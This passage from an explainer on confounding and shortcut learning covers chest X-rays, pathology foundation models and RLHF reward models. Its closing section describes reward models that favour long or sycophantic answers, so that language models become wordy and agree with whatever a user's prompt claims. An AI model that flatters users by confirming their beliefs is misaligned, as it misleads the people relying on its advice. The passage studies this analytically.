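They also propose a way to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary changes in recording conditions. A shortcut should hurt mainly the models that rely on it, whereas a poor telephone line should hurt all models about equally. Telephone compression raised the two detectors' costs by similar amounts, 81% and 68%. But this comparison used the 2021 recordings, on which added silence raised the costs by only 57% and 29%. The makers of that collection had already disrupted the shortcut by trimming silence from the real recordings. The idea seems sound, but the contrast in these numbers comes partly from comparing different datasets.

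### Finding candidate shortcuts automatically

UNMASK automates the choice of which feature to edit in text. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, it proposed 625 patterns. Repairing or discarding faulty code and merging duplicates left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then selected ten patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

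One way to test whether a classifier uses a pattern is to have a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing how the sentences are related. A second language model checks the rewrites. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, the original label was still right for 94. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, depended on six. For example, when two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the predicted probability that one follows from the other by 15 percentage points. Removing negation words such as "never" lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 8 percentage points.

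The tenth pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest association with a label, multiplying the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet the test did not show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. However, removing the pattern lowered the probability by about 7 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach statistical significance.

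Words like "superb" and "worst" predict a film review's label well, but rewriting reviews without them while preserving the tone changed model predictions by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested on reviews counted as a shortcut.

On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by 67 points. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, and the comment may be harmless without it. The method can measure how much a model depends on a feature, but a person has to judge whether the feature belongs to the intended concept. The effect of any single pattern may also be smaller than reported, because the rewrites often remove several patterns together.

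### Information a model contains but doesn't use

Researchers also look inside the network, at the numbers one layer passes to the next. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the hospital, from these numbers. If it succeeds, the property is *decodable*. This doesn't show that the model uses the property, though people sometimes assume it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent either, because the probe may be too simple to find it.

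*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain parts of the final layer, but replacing those parts with values from another image did not affect the answer. Making such replacements in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated a language model's internal features into those that only a probe relied on and those that also influenced the model's output. Removing features from the second set reversed the model's judgements of factual statements much more often than removing the same number from the first.

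*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes a network that recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's last internal layer with an AUROC of 0.91. To see whether the network used this information, the researchers compared the weights that the network and the probe applied to that layer. The two sets of weights were nearly at right angles, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the scanner had no influence. When they trained the network on data in which most images of each body part came from one scanner, the weights became more aligned.

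Comparing a model's weights with those of a linear probe for the confounder can detect a strong shortcut, but finding them at right angles doesn't rule one out. Suppose the layer has two numbers, each with variance 1 for any given scanner and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Changing the scanner raises the first by 0.8 and the second by 1. The best linear probe for the scanner then uses only the second number. A diagnosis that uses only the first has weights at right angles to the probe's, but it still shifts by 0.8 when the scanner changes.

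A shortcut usually isn't confined to a single layer either. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image networks into six blocks of layers, trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut, and found that no single block explained the whole effect. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the shortcut raised the error on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training the last layer on clean data and the rest on biased data removed about two thirds of this increase, but the reverse caused almost no increase. Apparently, the earlier layers make the background easy to use, and the last layer then makes too little use of the information about the bird that is still available. This method requires clean data and repeated training, so it is better suited to research than to checking a finished model.

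### What saliency maps highlight

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. The photographer's watermark in the horse pictures became a famous example because such a map highlighted it. Clark and colleagues tested whether such maps respond to what a network has learned. They compared networks trained with a watermark that predicted the animal, with an uninformative watermark, or with no watermark.

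All five mapping methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever networks they used. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than present but uninformative, explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps. With some methods, reversing the numerical coding of light and dark made the watermark seem less important than its surroundings.

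A watermark highlighted in a saliency map can suggest an image edit to test, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the watermark. Saliency maps are even less helpful for shortcuts without a clear location, such as overall brightness.

### When nobody suspects the confounder

Detecting a shortcut is much harder if nobody has thought of the confounder. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned some of them about possible misleading signals. Among participants who weren't warned, none of the three kinds of explanation tested effectively revealed the classifier's reliance on such a signal. Even with a warning, only one kind helped, and only for visible signals. That kind measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user has to name.

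Models that learn from images without labels have the same problem. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that its scientists found it in several widely used models of this type (Kauffmann et al., 2025). The models' representations often led to correct predictions but depended on artefacts in the data. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this, and systems that other developers build on such a model can have the same flaw.

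A developer can look for unknown shortcuts by comparing a model's mistakes on held-out data with its correct answers for the same true label. In the two-site example, the marker rule wrongly classifies 100 of 1,000 healthy patients as ill, all from site 1, and correctly classifies the other 900, all from site 0. Anything that separates these two sets of images is a candidate shortcut, including a metal token that nobody had noticed. The developer can then edit the token to test whether the model depends on it. The comparison doesn't work if the confounding is perfect, because the shortcut makes no mistakes on data from the same source.

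Automated searches for shortcuts can help too. On the CivilComments dataset, one such search, UNMASK, found patterns that the identity labels don't cover, such as frequent use of "you", but it missed mentions of men and women. It also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a line of code, such as a comment's topic or style.

When the confounder is unknown, the remaining option is to test the model on outside data, ideally from several sources. If each new hospital independently had a 50% chance of sharing the confounder, all five hospitals in a sample would share it only about 3% of the time. But hospitals that buy the same scanners and follow the same guidelines aren't independent, so testing at five of them may reveal little more than testing at one.

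## What happened when medical images were confounded?

Researchers discovered the best-known case of confounding in medical imaging when they tested networks at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The story of the metal token comes from this study.

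| | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 39 (1.0%) |

The rates differ partly because the hospitals scanned different kinds of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also explains some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, software extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports, and the Mount Sinai software counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

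The researchers used a standard image network, DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet. With the Mount Sinai and NIH data, they trained it on 70% of the patients, used 10% to choose settings and kept 20% for testing. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks.

### A score of 0.86 without looking at the lungs

Zech and colleagues report AUC, another abbreviation for AUROC. It is the share of pairs, each with one X-ray showing pneumonia and one without, in which the model gives the X-ray with pneumonia the higher score. A tie counts as half.

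Imagine a program that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one. Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia from these two hospitals, 91.5% come from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 without pneumonia, 79.9% come from the NIH. Drawing one X-ray at random from each group gives four kinds of pair:

| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Result |
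|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

The AUC is 0.731 plus half of 0.252, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues did the same with the test images, where the proportions are slightly different, and got 0.861. Many readers would take such a score as a sign of a useful diagnostic tool.

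### What the networks scored

The researchers trained one network on each hospital's images and a third on both together. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 on new patients from the hospitals it had trained on and 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 comes mostly from comparing patients across hospitals, which suggests that the difference is not simply the drop in performance people usually describe. The pooled network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH (bottom row), about the same as the networks trained on one hospital, so pooling the data barely changed how well it could tell ill from healthy patients at the same hospital. Given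 the shares of pairs above, the network must have been right about 98% of the time when comparing a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it.

The Indiana score is therefore in line with what the network could do within a single hospital, and the internal test score of 0.931 is badly misleading. Pooling didn't visibly harm the network, which had the highest score of the three in Indiana, although with only 39 cases there, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

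These results alone don't prove that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images can't have learned that pneumonia is rarer at NIH, yet it also scored higher on the combined test set (0.862) than on either hospital's images alone. Perhaps bedridden patients' images look more like pneumonia cases, or perhaps their lungs really are worse. Either could also explain some of the pooled network's success across hospitals.

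### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%), and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

The token, which technicians use to mark left and right, had a particularly strong influence. The heat maps that highlight it come from this hospital-recognising network, not from a pneumonia detector, a detail that is often left out when the study is retold. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or image compression could all make the hospital identifiable in this way.

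Images from a single hospital can be confounded too. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

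### Changing only the disease rates

A network that *can* recognise the hospital need not use it to predict pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and it was the same for men and women. Only the split of the cases between the hospitals varied. The column for ranking by hospital alone follows from the rates, by the same calculation as before:

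| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network performed equally well on the internal and Indiana data. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not.

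This is stronger evidence than the gap between 0.931 and 0.815, which could have other causes, since Indiana has different patients and curators labelled its images by hand. The five datasets have the same hospitals, labelling rules and number of patients. The balanced network's score of 0.732 also shows that Indiana's images are not unusually hard.

The bottom two rows seem the most informative. If Mount Sinai patients simply looked sicker, moving the cases to Mount Sinai would raise the internal score even for a network that did not use information about the hospital, and moving them to the NIH should lower it, but the score rose both times.

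The experiment changes more than the pneumonia rates. In the most extreme datasets, nearly all the positive examples come from one hospital, so the kind of pneumonia the network learns from changes too. The decline in the Indiana column is also less certain than the rise in the internal column. Indiana has only 39 cases, so the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

### Which variable is the confounder?

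The causal graph for the X-rays has two branches:

patient population → disease → shadow on the lung

patient population → site → marks on the image

Here "patient population" means the kind of people a hospital treats. The backdoor path runs from the marks back to the site, back to the population and then forwards to the disease. Strictly speaking, the population is the confounder, because it influences both the disease and, through the site, the marks. The site has no arrow to the disease, but it lies on the path, so comparing patients within one site closes the path.

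However, the network learns to predict the recorded label, which isn't quite the same as the disease. Mount Sinai's looser labelling adds an arrow from site to label, so the site influences both the marks and the label and is a confounder in the full sense.

Molecular data can be confounded in the same way. *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, published in 2013, describes two clinics whose patients have different prognoses and whose staff process specimens differently. A predictor built from their pooled data may detect only how the specimens were processed. The paper recommends showing that the predictor can predict outcomes within each clinic.

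An image can contain a misleading mark without a confounder, because the disease itself can lead to a treatment that leaves the mark. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray, so a network may learn to detect tubes instead. As Zech and colleagues point out, a shortcut based on common medical practice may work at every hospital. Testing at outside hospitals would then not reveal the problem, and the network would fail on untreated patients, for whom doctors need it most.

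### Predicting mutations from tissue slides

In pathology, a tumour's properties can be confounded with one another. A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Detecting one usually takes a laboratory test, so researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from images of stained tissue, which hospitals already have. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that such networks often learn a mixture of traits that tend to occur together.

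The study included 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Two of the models tested, CLAM and SlideGraph, learn directly from whole slides. CLAM learns how much weight to give each small patch of the slide, and SlideGraph represents the slide as a network of connected regions. The researchers later added predictors built on TITAN, a large model pretrained on about 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports.

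The main example is from colorectal cancer. Some of these tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Tumours with MSI often have a mutation in the gene BRAF, while other colorectal tumours rarely do. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that 60 of those 150 and 40 of the other 850 have the mutation. A model that detects MSI perfectly, but no other sign of the mutation, would have an AUC of 0.75 for predicting the mutation across all 1,000 tumours. Among only the tumours with MSI, or only those without it, its AUC would be 0.5.

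Dawood and colleagues found this dependence in both directions. The AUC for MSI fell substantially when they separated tumours by BRAF status, and so did the AUC for BRAF when they separated them by MSI. Confusing the two matters because their treatments differ. MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, whereas doctors treat the common BRAF mutation by combining drugs that block the BRAF protein with other drugs.

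Grade is a second source of confusion. Pathologists assign it by judging how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope. The peer review file for *Confounding factors and biases abound* gives AUCs for predicting mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. The models used TITAN's features and came from one public collection of tumours, TCGA; the other collection, CPTAC, served as an outside test:

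| Model | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high-grade only | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker at a time | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Restricting the test to high-grade tumours lowers every score, but in TCGA the models keep most of their advantage over guessing. Moving from TCGA to CPTAC lowers the scores more. Dawood and colleagues attribute that larger drop to a different association between grade and mutation in CPTAC. In TCGA, TP53 mutations are more common in high-grade tumours.

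In another of their comparisons, a TP53 model's AUC among high-grade tumours fell from 0.70 in TCGA to 0.36 in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. They suggest the same explanation, but it can't fully explain the drop. AUC doesn't depend on how common the mutation is, so a change in frequency alone wouldn't change it among tumours of a single grade. The mutation's association with some other trait in TCGA may be reversed in CPTAC, or there may be too few tumours for a reliable estimate.

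Grade may also not be a confounder here. If a TP53 mutation makes a tumour grow in a more disorderly way, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, just as the shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia. A model that uses grade would then be using real evidence, and holding grade fixed would remove some of it. But grade is not specific to TP53, and the pathologist has already recorded it.

Comparing AI systems with tumour grade alone avoids this causal question. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports that AI systems reached accuracy scores of just over 80% on certain biomarkers, while grade alone reached about 75%. The AI systems therefore added about five percentage points to the accuracy available from information the hospital already had.

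### What the reviewers objected to

One of the paper's three reviewers for *Nature Biomedical Engineering* asked whether the problem lay in the particular models, since other groups had reported good results from models that predict many properties together. In response, Dawood and colleagues added the TITAN predictors, including those that predict several biomarkers at once, and found the same pattern. They also replied that the earlier work reported overall accuracy without checking whether it held in subgroups. The new results make it unlikely that the choice of model explains the problem.

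A second reviewer suspected that the changes in accuracy came from differences between groups of patients rather than tumour biology. The researchers compared breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker and found only small differences in age and sex, at most moderate differences in race, and larger differences in grade. They then repeated the analysis on 717 White patients. The AUC for oestrogen receptor status, which guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 across all grades and 0.66 in the lowest grade.

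They also trained separate breast cancer models within each grade, and the AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model had fewer tumours to learn from, which alone could lower the AUC.

The same reviewer wanted a method that built the links between biomarkers into the model. Dawood and colleagues replied that their aim was to evaluate existing methods, and that predicting several biomarkers together had not solved the problem. They doubt that more data alone would solve it, because a dataset would need to include nearly every plausible combination of biomarkers. Without those combinations, a model has few tumours from which to learn to tell two biomarkers apart.

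Another objection was that an oncologist would have little reason to accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard laboratory test gives the answer directly. The researchers agreed that the predictors should not replace such tests, but they see a use for them in deciding whom to test first and in research where too little tissue is left for further tests. When the third reviewer asked what accuracy would be "sufficiently high", the researchers declined to set one threshold. They said that replacing a laboratory test would require comparable performance in studies at several sites, with stable results across subgroups.

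Only the third reviewer, who had called the paper excellent from the start, sent a report on the revised version, and the editors accepted the paper based on that report. The file doesn't show whether the other two reviewers found the answers convincing.

### The laboratory's signature

The checks on age, sex, race and grade leave out the laboratory that prepared the slide. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. Many pathology tools now use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of unlabelled images. These models turn each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers, and other developers then train a simple classifier on those numbers.

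De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly. Their robustness index is

number of neighbours with the same cancer type / number of neighbours from the same centre

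added up over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score the researchers discuss, at 0.74, and was less robust than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's output 99.3% of the time, compared with 83% for the cancer type. A score of 1 isn't much of an achievement, incidentally. In this dataset, a model whose output was pure noise would score about 1 as well, so the index means little without a measure of how well the model recognises cancer.

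The researchers also classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, when the vote was wrong, checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied patches, so a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre if the centre had no effect on the model. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The centre did not predict which of the two cancers a patch showed, so it wasn't a shortcut here, but it still caused errors because the model represented patches from the same centre similarly whatever disease they contained.

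*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) presents PathoROB, a larger public benchmark built by members of the same group. PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. All 20 foundation models the researchers tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' output with 88% to 98% accuracy.

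PathoROB uses a revised robustness index, on which 1 means full robustness. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

According to Kömen and colleagues, these models learn to recognise hospitals because the pretraining methods reward them for capturing any difference between images, including technical ones. Pretraining doesn't involve predicting diagnoses, so a correlation between hospital and disease can't be the cause. The hospital becomes a shortcut later, when someone trains a classifier on data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated. In one of their examples, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital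 as normal.

Developers have since used PathoROB to measure improvements. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, about as high as the best of the original 20. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a similar approach raised every tested model's score by 0.05 to 0.37, and the scores converged at around 0.9. The models that were initially least robust gained the most, with a small loss in how consistently neighbouring patches in the TCGA data shared a biological class.

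## How does confounding enter language models trained on human preferences?

Doctors can usually check a pneumonia diagnosis with further tests, but developers have no such test for whether a chatbot's advice is good. Instead, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then train a *reward model* to predict these choices by giving each answer a number called the reward, and train the language model to write answers that get high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is meant to measure the quality of an answer, but the labels used to train the reward model only record which of two answers somebody chose.

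### From choices to rewards

Most reward models turn rewards into predicted choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers and r is the reward, then

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimises the log loss on the recorded choices, as for an ordinary classifier.

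Only the difference between the two answers' rewards matters, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. For example, difficult questions might get longer answers and leave users less satisfied, but this alone can't make a reward model favour short answers. To bias the comparison, a confounder must affect the two answers differently or change how people weigh the answers' features.

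Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model that has already had some fine-tuning, according to Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. This layer is often just a weighted sum of the language model's internal numbers. Those numbers also capture length and style, so the reward model can use these features from the start.

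### Users who write their own prompts

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat each comparison like a case in a drug trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. The developer wants to know what people would choose if they saw other texts, but the data contain only their choices between the texts they saw.

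The developer can work this out from the data if three assumptions hold. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the one this person would make when shown these texts. *Unconfoundedness* means that the texts a person sees are independent of that person's preferences. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness fails when people write the prompts themselves and then judge the answers, which is a common way to collect preference data. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and also prefer detailed, technical answers. Their expertise influences both the prompt and the choice of answer, which creates a backdoor path between the two, so this is confounding in the strict sense.

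As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all users are experts. Specialised questions make up 90% of the questions experts ask and 10% of those other people ask. Experts choose the technical answer over the plain one 80% of the time, and other people choose it 30% of the time, whether or not the question is specialised.

| Question | Share asked by experts | Technical answer chosen | Technical answer chosen if questions were assigned at random |
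|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Everyday | 10% | 35% | 55% |

A reward model trained on these choices scores the technical answer 1.1 higher than the other answer for specialised questions and 0.6 lower for everyday ones, although the type of question doesn't affect anyone's preference. Its predictions are right on average as long as the same people keep asking the same questions. But a patient just diagnosed with a rare disease will also ask a specialised question and get a technical answer, which 70% of non-experts would not choose.

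Assigning the questions at random would remove the confounding, but users would still disagree. The reward model would then score technical answers slightly higher for everybody, because users choose them 55% of the time, and most non-experts would still get the answer they like less. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat such differences between users as a separate problem from confounding.

If the developer knows who is an expert, the model can learn each group's preferences separately. This requires overlap, so the data must include some experts who ask everyday questions and non-experts who ask specialised ones.

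Positivity cannot hold literally for text, because nobody could collect choices for every possible prompt and pair of answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that preferences depend on a limited number of features, such as truthfulness or tone, and require only that every combination of features can occur. Even this weaker requirement may fail. For example, if work-related questions almost always get formal answers, the data contain little information about whether the people who ask them want formality.

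### When two good features go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment tested what happens when some combinations of features are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers in which every answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They calculated a true reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and labelled the answer with the higher reward as preferred, without using human choices. The reward model received the texts and labels but not the scores.

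The researchers assembled four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly an answer's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in following instructions. They tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation. They also tested it on conflicting pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The last column of the table comes from their formula for normally distributed scores:

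| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs | Expected share of conflicting pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

If one answer is better on both features, a model will choose it regardless of how it weighs them. Only pairs where the features conflict show how much each one matters, and a strong correlation leaves few such pairs. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is closest to what a developer would get from the full collection.

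Even with no correlation in training, accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower on conflicting pairs, probably because the two advantages partly cancel, leaving the answers closer in quality. Correlation in training lowered accuracy on these pairs by up to another 6.7 points. However, this experiment has no users with different aims, and both features count towards the reward. It shows that poor overlap, which makes confounding harder to correct, lowers accuracy, but it does not test confounding itself.

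### When the rater's aim determines the prompt

The second experiment does test confounding, using HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. One part contains requests for help, and raters chose the more helpful answer. The other contains prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the less harmful answer counts as preferred. The rater's objective therefore determined both the type of prompt and the basis for the choice. Other researchers later added artificial labels showing which answer would be preferred under the other objective.

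This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary how often the prompt type matched the objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original dataset). They trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons for each level and compared three designs. All three received the objective as an input, but not the prompt type.

The *base* model feeds the text and the objective into a single network. The *multihead* model first turns the text into a list of numbers without using the objective, then passes the list to a separate output network for each objective. The *adversarial* model adds another network that predicts the objective from the list. Training adjusts the list to make this prediction fail, which should remove information about the prompt type while keeping whatever determines the preference.

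The table shows the accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a request for help judged by harmlessness:

| Prompt type matches objective in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matched cases, by contrast, the base model's accuracy rose from 60.9% without confounding to 64.1% with complete confounding, and the adversarial model's rose from 66.3% to 68.4%. A developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would conclude that the confounded data produced better reward models.

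The multihead model seems to be a better design in general but not a protection against confounding, since its lead over the base model is largest without confounding (2.9 points) and almost gone at 90% (0.4 points). These results don't really support Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's interpretation that separating the text from the objective makes a model more robust to the correlation. The adversarial part looks more like a protection, because its additional gain rises from 0.8 points without confounding to 2.7 at 80% and 2.6 at 90%.

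At 100%, both designs do worse than the base model, and all three score below 55%, when guessing would score 50%. In that case, no training example shows how somebody concerned about harm would judge an ordinary request, and changing the network can't supply that information.

These gains also depend on knowing each rater's objective, which real datasets rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from background information.

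How much of this counts as an error is debatable. A reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF data can learn to judge responses to dangerous-sounding requests by harmlessness and all other responses by helpfulness, which may be roughly what a developer wants. But this rule would fail for harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

### Long answers and agreeable answers

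The best-known shortcuts in reward models are features of the answer. One is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between length and reward as a recurring problem that leads to wordy language models. Another is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with them. Both can help predict which answer people choose, but a long or agreeable answer isn't necessarily a good one.

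An answer's length can predict whether raters choose it because the two share a common cause. Suppose the two answers in each pair come from different language models, one of which gives more accurate and longer answers. Which model wrote an answer then affects both its quality and its length. Even if raters care only about quality, the reward model can learn to favour longer answers.

But raters may also favour length itself, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough and they don't have time to check it. Length then directly causes the choice, and no confounder is needed to explain the association. A reward model that scores long answers higher has learned the raters' preferences correctly, but their choices don't measure what the developer means by quality. Removing the confounding would not correct that.

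Ordinary comparison data may not show whether raters prefer longer answers or better ones. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the time. Raters could always be choosing the better answer, which is the longer one in 70% of pairs, or they could be choosing the longer answer 70% of the time regardless of quality. One could test this by padding answers with words that add nothing and asking raters to compare the padded and original versions. Raters who care only about quality would split about evenly, while raters who like length would choose the padded version 70% of the time.

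Researchers can also pad an answer and check whether the reward changes, but this tests only the reward model. Yang and colleagues give the example of a maths solution whose predicted reward depends on its length although the solution itself is no better. Such a result shows that the reward model relies on length, but not whether it learned this from a common cause or from raters who like long answers. In their causal graph, Yang and colleagues assume that length and sycophantic phrasing don't influence the true reward. This assumption is about what people ought to value, so it can't show what the raters did value.

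The evidence for a common cause is therefore much stronger for the rater's objective than for length. In HH-RLHF, we know that the objective shaped both the prompts and the choices, because the data were collected that way. A correlation between length and reward could arise with or without a common cause. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions explain the same choices equally well, however many choices one collects, so a spurious feature can look just like one that matters.

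Length is also somewhat relevant to quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers often need more words and that the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story. A reward model may also detect completeness or correctness only imperfectly. It would then give length some weight even if raters ignored it, just as the metal token got some weight when the scan was noisy.

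The user's own opinion can be a confounder of the kind that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. Someone who believes that a certain diet cures migraines may mention this in the prompt and then choose the answer that confirms it because that answer seems correct. The opinion influences both the prompt and the choice, so the reward model may learn that a good answer agrees with whatever the prompt claims.

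Showing the same prompt and answers to people who don't share the opinion would help test this. If they don't prefer the agreeing answer, the preference depended on who was rating. But this wouldn't show whether the original users enjoyed being agreed with or thought the answer was right. If the new raters also prefer it, the answer may be better in some other way, such as having a friendlier tone.

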